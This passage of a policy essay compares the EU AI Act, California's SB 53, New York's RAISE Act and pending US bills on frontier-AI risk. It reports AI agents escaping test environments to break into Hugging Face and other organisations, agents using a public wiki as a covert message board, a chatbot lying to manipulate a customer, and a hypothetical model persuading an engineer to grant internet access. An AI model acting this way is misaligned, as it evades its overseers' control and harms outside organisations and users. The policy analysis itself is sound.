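- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same result
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly because of it
- predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality
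- building face databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- working out someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions
- making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent
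- making child sexual abuse material

These rules target specific practices. A company can sell face recognition that unlocks a phone, but it can't build its database by indiscriminately scraping people's photos. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions.

### What counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the Act forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a manipulative system. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot in France. When a lonely customer tries to cancel, the chatbot claims it will die in pain, and he spends his €8,000 savings on upgrades to keep it alive. A regulator would have to establish five things.

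**The act.** The company must have sold the system, put it into service or used it. Here it sold it.

To be banned, a system must use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive ones. The chatbot's claim is a lie, but the company might say that nobody wrote it. Models can learn in training that pleading keeps customers, and lawyers could argue about whether a learned trick is purposeful. The case against the company would be much stronger if it had seen the complaints and had not changed the chatbot.

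The technique must be intended to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Since the effect is enough, good intentions are no defence on this point. An advertisement that makes a product look attractive would not normally qualify.

**The decision.** The customer must have done something he would not otherwise have done. His attempt to cancel is good evidence of that.

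The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to someone else. Losing €8,000 in savings probably qualifies, but an unwanted €10 subscription probably doesn't. Because harm need only be reasonably likely, a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, which partly answers Hernández's objection to rules that define AI by its outcome.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. A company with an aggressive sales chatbot therefore can't be certain whether the Act bans the chatbot's tactics.

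The Act's ban on manipulative AI applies to selling a system, putting it into service or using it, so it doesn't stop a laboratory from training a model that manipulates people better than any human con artist. If the finished model later persuaded an engineer to give it internet access, the case might fit several parts of the ban's test quite well, but the remedy would be a fine on the company afterwards.

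### The bans added in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the two newest prohibitions to the Act in July. Michael McNamara, a member who helped steer it through Parliament, called the first "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement.

The regulation's preamble says the ban should not prevent companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate such images. A company breaks the law by selling a system, or putting it into service, if it intends the system to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the law by doing so if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions, such as filters, training the model to refuse, and monitoring for abuse.

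For a general image generator, the second case works more like a safety duty than a ban, because the product is lawful only with good safeguards. The preamble also exempts people who test a system's compliance by trying to produce child abuse material. ControlAI's British draft has no such exemption for safety work.

Drafters of a superintelligence ban could copy this by punishing missing safeguards rather than the ability itself, which would be much easier on the Manchester security firm. But while an inspector can check an image generator by typing in a few hundred requests, nobody can safely reproduce a severe loss of control to see whether the safeguards hold.

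### Which models get the extra duties

The Act's stricter duties cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale damage to health, safety, security, basic rights or society. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

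Comparing a model with other models avoids a difficulty in the Sanders–Casar bill, because nobody has to decide which humans to test against. The standard also rises as models improve. But the comparison shows only which models are most capable, not whether any of them is dangerous.

The Act presumes that a model qualifies as one of the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1, because of its abilities or its reach. Heim and Koessler recommend using a threshold in much the same way.

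Once a model qualifies, Article 55 requires its developer to:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the model
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

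### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the Code, loss of control includes models that deceive people, resist changes to their goals, copy themselves or seek power.

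The memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, by Pistillo (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. ControlAI would criminalise AI research that is steered by AI. The Code instead requires developers to test models for this ability and to tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how they use a model to develop other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

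A developer that follows the Code decides in advance how much risk it will accept, usually by describing levels of ability that would be too dangerous without better safeguards. It then tests the model against those levels. Under the measures Pistillo quotes, it may "only proceed with the development", sale or use of the model if it finds the risks acceptable.

On paper this is a conditional ban, and it covers development as well as sale. If a developer found that its next model might evade shutdown and had no adequate safeguard, it would have to stop. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and does much of the testing itself. Tegmark wanted independent experts with no financial stake to make that decision. The AI Office can challenge a developer whose limits are absurdly lax, but it would be disputing a technical judgement with the people who know the model best.

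Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The 2026 amendments describe codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Office's four main powers.

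| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The office can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before it makes an order under Article 93, it will usually hold talks with the company. The company can offer commitments in these talks, and the Commission can then make them binding.

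A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for neglecting the risk of loss of control and up to €3.5 billion for selling a nudification app. The difference may reflect how clear the violation is, since a company can easily avoid selling such an app but could get a risk assessment wrong in good faith. The ranking is still odd for anyone who thinks the worst case is human extinction.

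The EU's power to order a model's withdrawal from the European market matters more than the fines, because that market is large. But the power applies only to that market. A company could obey the order and keep running the same model in California, and a system that had escaped its developer's control would not stop at the EU's border.

The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most products, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. To oversee these products, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. These powers are less useful for a data centre outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

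### A model that never leaves the company

A hypothetical Californian company trains its best model yet, using 10^26 operations. It gives the model only to its own staff in San Francisco and Paris, who use it to write code for the next model. A dangerous model might well start out this way. Pistillo notes that even GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

The Act mostly doesn't apply to a model while the company is only training and testing it. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service, as quoted in Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in inno3's *Open source and AI*, also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before marketing them.

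The legal position changes when staff start using the model for their daily work, because the Act applies to a system that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". The coding tool in Paris seems to fit that phrase, and the one in San Francisco does not. Pistillo suggests the Act might also apply if the San Francisco tool's output goes to colleagues in Paris.

The company would probably rely on another exemption, for AI that it developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is debatable whether writing code for a commercial product is scientific research. The company's claim would also be weaker if its Paris lawyers used the same tool to draft contracts, because the tool would then have another purpose.

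If the company lost that argument, the immediate effect would be small. The bans in Article 5 would apply, so it could not use the tool to read its Paris employees' emotions. But a coding assistant is not one of the high-risk uses the Act regulates closely, such as sorting job applications.

Article 55 contains the duties relevant to loss of control, and they apply to models on the EU market. The Act's preamble treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It excepts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The Paris staff are using the model to build the company's next product, so a regulator could argue that the exception does not apply. Pistillo considers the whole question open.

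Finally, if the company plans to sell the model in Europe next year, the duties apply across the model's "entire lifecycle", including development before the sale. Pistillo reads this as compatible with the exclusion for development, though the company might argue that the two conflict.

| What the company does | Article 5 bans | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model, with no plan to sell it | No | No |
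| Lets only San Francisco staff use it | Probably not | Probably not |
| Lets Paris staff use it | Probably | Disputed |
| Trains it for later sale in the EU | Not yet | Probably |

The model could be equally dangerous in all four rows. A company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to keep its most dangerous model to itself and outside Europe, which is roughly the opposite of what a rule against loss of control should encourage. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell a model that cost billions to train, but that would not help if the company thought the model was most valuable for building its successor.

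### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received them, and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission acknowledged that it had an incident report from the company but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. The Code sets a five-day deadline for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, so if the episode counts as one, the date could show whether OpenAI reported it on time.

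On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for these companies "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions to leading developers included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

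By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January.

If it does, the worked example will no longer be hypothetical. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers them. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exclusion for testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. But that phrase describes planned trials with human participants and official approval, so an agent that escapes by accident is not an obvious example.

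The Commission's better argument is that the companies failed to assess a risk from developing models they sell. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. This argument would depend largely on whether the companies already sold, or planned to sell, the models that escaped. OpenAI might also have a defence against a fine because it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, before the Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August.

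### Complaints that the Act is too broad or too weak

Some researchers think the Act already covers too much. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under it. The research exemption doesn't fit them well because anyone can download their work and use it for something else. This is a fair complaint about the drafting, but it has little to do with the duties on the most capable models, because a doctoral student would not come close to the threshold of 10^25 operations.

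EU legislators have accepted part of the complaint about the Act's burdens. In the 2026 amendments, they acknowledged that compliance has been more burdensome than expected and postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties on systemic-risk models. Users are also worse off when developers delay or withhold models in the EU, as Smith pointed out.

Others worry that companies can escape the Act too easily. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A company might arrange its activities to stay outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. The Californian company could try all three by keeping its model away from Paris, calling its work scientific research, and disputing that the model poses a systemic risk.

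Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post" and said he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao [高], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Incident reporting is supposed to prevent the EU from finding out this way. But if OpenAI thought a test was exempt, it might also have thought it had nothing to report.

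The AI Office may not have enough people to evaluate models itself. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. The leading laboratories can also pay good evaluators far more than a regulator can.

The Act leaves unclear whether it covers a model that its developer never sells. More staff would not resolve this, but legislators could by extending Article 55 explicitly to internal use, which California's SB 53 already mentions.

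## US rules for frontier developers that stop short of a ban

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, a Senate bill would set up government testing, and a House bill would provide for outside assessors and emergency orders. Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft. None of the five would ban building superintelligence. They differ most over whether anyone other than its developer could stop a dangerous model.

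| Rule | Who is covered | What counts as catastrophic | What developers must do | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
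| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
| S. 2938, pending | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No figure | Submit models for government testing before release | Release is illegal if the developer won't take part |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | As in California | Publish a framework; hire auditors and assessors; report incidents within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce |
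| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Same figures | Undergo outside evaluation | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

### California and New York

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and send the state's emergency office both their risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. The assessments include risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's law may not cover.

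The codified definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will cause harm on the scale in the table. In that incident, the model must evade the control of its developer or user, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The law would not apply if people gradually handed over so many decisions that they lost control, because no single incident would do the damage.

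SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model, but it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised to halt development when a model became too dangerous, the company would break the law by continuing. This gives promises like the ones Sanders and Casar quote some legal force, but not much, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and a company can delete the promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

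New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a rewritten version without the conditional ban on release. The rewrite also dropped third-party audits and protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

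New York's rewritten RAISE Act borrows key definitions from California's SB 53 but is stricter in some ways. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The rulemaking power may matter more than the deadline, because New York's regulator can fill some gaps without new legislation, while California's legislature has to change the law if SB 53 misses something important.

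### Government tests before release

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. It would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part in the testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

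This differs from licensing because a developer would have to submit its model for testing but would not need a passing result. Even if the department concluded that a model was likely to escape human control and reported this to Congress, the company could then release it. The bill also does not restrict internal use, because its ban on release applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

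S. 2938 lists the incidents the department should look for, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and damage to labour markets, but it gives no casualty figures. It describes loss of control as including a system that acts against its instructions or outside its intended scope. This would cover both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and a chatbot that answers in French when told to use English. Such a broad description does little harm in a testing programme, but it would be a serious problem if Congress later used the same words in a ban. Congress might well do so, since under the bill the department would propose permanent rules and consider options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely.

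### Outside assessors and emergency orders

The main bill now before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills or parts of the same effort had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

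Every developer that has trained a model above the threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish a report with each release. The heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed assessor to judge the quality of the framework.

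Under SB 53, a company can follow a poor plan and still comply with the law. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for the plan, and the assessor would examine the company's actual precautions, including those for internal use, at least every six months.

The assessor's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has benefits worth $2 trillion and a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

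0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion,

so the model passes. It would fail if the chance of disaster were 3%. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear reactors implies a much stricter rule, a fixed limit on risk that no amount of benefit can buy off. The FRONTIER Act's test is how we treat many ordinary risks, but here the company collects much of the benefit while everyone bears the risk.

An assessor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order repeatedly, but only with a new finding each time. The order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the model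 into a new one. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for ten years.

The government can use this power to stop a model, even one that never leaves the laboratory, but it has to show that the danger is present or impending. If a company began training a far more capable system and nobody knew whether people could control it, the secretary might not have enough evidence to intervene. Tegmark's licensing scheme would put the burden of proof on the company, so the system could not go ahead while that remained unknown.

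The bill would also limit the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give reasons and defend a final order in court. That would be a large improvement on the unexplained blocks on releases that the advocacy group ARI described in August. A determined administration might still claim to be acting on other grounds.

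### Anthropic's alternative

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the scale in the table, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

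The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to issue the order, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. But the government would already have to prove a catastrophic risk, so that harm would be part of the case. Delay is a bigger worry, because a judge deciding a technical dispute from scratch might take weeks, and a model that had evaded its developer's controls would be loose in the meantime.

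Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit rating agencies are a precedent. They took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2008.

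The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem because developers would choose their own assessors. The government would have to license assessors and revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. However, the Act would also make assessors immune from most lawsuits. Losing a licence is a serious threat to a small firm, but revoking it after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

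Hashim likes parts of Anthropic's draft and thinks its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. That restriction is hard to defend when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might come next year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. The draft makes most sense as protection against officials acting arbitrarily. That concern is legitimate, but narrower than the risks Anthropic warns about.

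### Regulating the company instead of the model

All four public texts start with 10^26 operations of training, although developers can increasingly improve their models without crossing such a line.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating the company. If it spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, the law would apply to the way it runs its business, however it trains its models. Regulators could look at who has access to the model's weights, whether managers listen to the safety team, and how staff contain experiments. Bank supervisors work in much the same way. They judge whether a bank is good at deciding which loans to make, rather than whether each loan is dangerous.

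New York and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, seem to have moved in this direction. New York replaced its compute test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. But these tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. The table compares them with Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold.

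| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion a year in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant laboratory whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| A start-up that spends $3 billion a year, exceeds 10^26 FLOP and sells nothing | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Caught |
| DeepSeek when it trained R1 | Not caught | Not caught | Probably not caught |

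Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to build superintelligence before selling any other product. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company with no revenue would not need a safety framework, however much money its investors gave it. Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test and keeping the spending test.

The House bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if the worry is that cheaper chips will bring too many ordinary companies under the law, but not if the worry is that better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

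A spending test can misclassify companies. A carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software that has nothing to do with superintelligence, so the law should count only spending on general-purpose models. A small company that copies the leaders cheaply would still fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore suits frontier companies better than those a year behind, which is reasonable if new dangers appear first at the frontier.

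Regulating the company also determines only who has duties. If its staff find that a model resists shutdown, someone still has to decide whether it is too dangerous to keep running.

### What the law required after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its agents left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake.

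The gap is in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hurt nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident met either condition. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have been more likely to cover the incident because its definition included critical failures of a developer's technical controls.

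OpenAI still had to follow its published framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law keeps those summaries out of public records, so outsiders cannot check what they contained. New York's law had not taken effect, and the federal texts were only proposals.

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly in July. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that other AI companies then disclosed worrying incidents of their own, which is a point in favour of voluntary disclosure. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not satisfied with what OpenAI disclosed. On 16 November he sued the company, blaming a lack of safeguards for the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

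*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, the state would have received within days, under a better reporting rule, information it spent months trying to get.

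Bonta, like the four nonprofits, is relying on California's general law against unfair business practices, which also covers misleading advertisements. The state's attorney general used this law to go to court over the most famous frontier AI incident, even though California has a law written specifically for frontier AI.

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury and lists "loss of control of such model" as a reportable incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack within 72 hours, and perhaps all of the 80 or more other cases too. The bill does not define loss of control, so developers could dispute whether minor cases count. Even so, a federal office with 80 reports from one company, and more from its rivals, could learn which safeguards keep failing. Ball wants standards to come from this kind of experience.

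The reporting deadline starts only when a developer learns of an incident. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out that its agents had reached the internet. A reporting rule cannot help during that time, so the law also needs rules on containment and monitoring. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, has been trying since the attack to add containment language to the House bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to "expand safeguards" in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

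### Two voluntary pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the research model gained limited internet access.

None of the American rules on frontier AI required either pause. OpenAI decided what to stop, what to fix and when to start again. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are valuable, and the company made them faster than Congress could have required them. But OpenAI can reverse them, and a rival under more financial pressure might not have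 paused.

To order a pause under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have had to argue that the next escape might kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near either threshold, and the bill does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. The argument would have been weak in July and somewhat stronger in September, after a second failure of containment. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have had to agree, and the 11-day pause in September might have ended before the hearing was over.

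A duty to stop after a containment failure would be easier to apply, because nobody would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe or decide whether the model was close to superintelligence. If a model reached the internet without permission, its developer would have to suspend that kind of training until an outside assessor had checked the fix.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, think governments should focus less on stopping models and more on helping society withstand them. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, once they had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly for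 similar reasons, especially in places like hospitals, where mistakes are dangerous.

If they are right, society has time to notice problems and adapt. Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, and much of it has nothing to do with AI models. An email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. A hospital with good backups can survive an attack by a criminal gang or an AI agent.

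They also argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands makes society more fragile. Such a policy needs extraordinary international enforcement, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. It concentrates the technology in a few organisations, so one leak or bad decision matters more. It can also keep good tools from defenders. They would want to protect work such as the British government's use of AI to find flaws in its own software.

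In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes the world. They point to a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can check and its performance on more open-ended work. The evidence from 2026 fits this quite well. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, while the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an office employee.

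So they want governments to reform slow institutions and invest in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. Most of the rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are compatible with this. A power company can't prepare for attacks it has never heard of, but it could learn what to expect from incident reports. The Hugging Face incident is also decent evidence for their view, because both companies recovered from it.

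### When there is no recovery

Resilience presupposes that people survive the first disaster and remain in charge afterwards. Suppose a disaster has probability p and causes damage H, and society can eventually repair a share s of it. The expected lasting loss is

p × (1 − s) × H.

For a cyberattack on a bank, s might be 0.95, and better backups would raise it. For extinction or a permanent loss of control, s is zero by definition, so the only way to reduce the loss is to reduce p.

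Resilience can also make it harder for an AI to seize power, because the AI might have to break into several well-defended systems. If three barriers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in eight succeeds. Independence is a fair assumption for attacks by ordinary criminals. But a system much more capable than its opponents would look for a weakness the barriers share, such as the software they all run on or the people who can switch them off, so its chance of success would be much higher than one in eight.

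Slow adoption offers less protection than it seems to, because AI companies adopt their own models immediately. They don't need approval from a hospital board or bank regulator to use their newest model to build the next one. METR's November estimate suggests that this is already speeding up progress. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani can correctly reply that even a very capable system has to act in the outside world before it can do much damage, and that the outside world is slow and full of obstacles. But AI agents can affect organizations that haven't adopted them, as they did when they got into Hugging Face's systems.

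The resilience argument is therefore strongest against broad bans. ControlAI's draft would threaten British firms that train AI to find software flaws, and the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw the same work in the United States through some of its precursor traits. A ban limited to superintelligence would let defenders keep using these tools. If someone could define superintelligence, governments could adopt that ban and improve backups too.

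## Which policy debates each approach covers

Legislatures have limited time and are unlikely to pass everything campaigners proposed in 2025 and 2026, so it matters which problems each approach would leave unaddressed. In the table, "direct" means a rule forbids or controls the problem itself, and "indirect" means it makes the problem better or worse as a side effect. Where the examples of an approach differ, the cell shows the strongest effect.

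| Approach | Loss of control | Biological and cyber misuse | Child safety | Jobs | Copyright | Discrimination | Open-weight models | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class ban (FLI Statement, nonprofits' lawsuit) | Direct | Indirect | None | Indirect | None | None | Indirect | Indirect |
| Precursor ban (Sanders–Casar bill, ControlAI's UK draft) | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | None | None | Direct | Indirect |
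| Compute limit (MIRI's draft treaty, S. 4214) | Direct | Indirect | None | Indirect | None | None | Indirect | Indirect |
| Business-model ban (GUARD Act) | None | None | Direct | None | None | None | None | Indirect |
| Banned practices (EU AI Act, Article 5) | Indirect | None | Direct | None | None | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Developer duties (SB 53, RAISE Act, S. 2938, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft, EU duties on models) | Direct | Direct | None | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |

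"Jobs" here means people losing work to AI. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The debate is about whether developers should be free to do this with powerful models. The Sanders–Casar bill is also a class ban, but the table lists it by its precursor traits.

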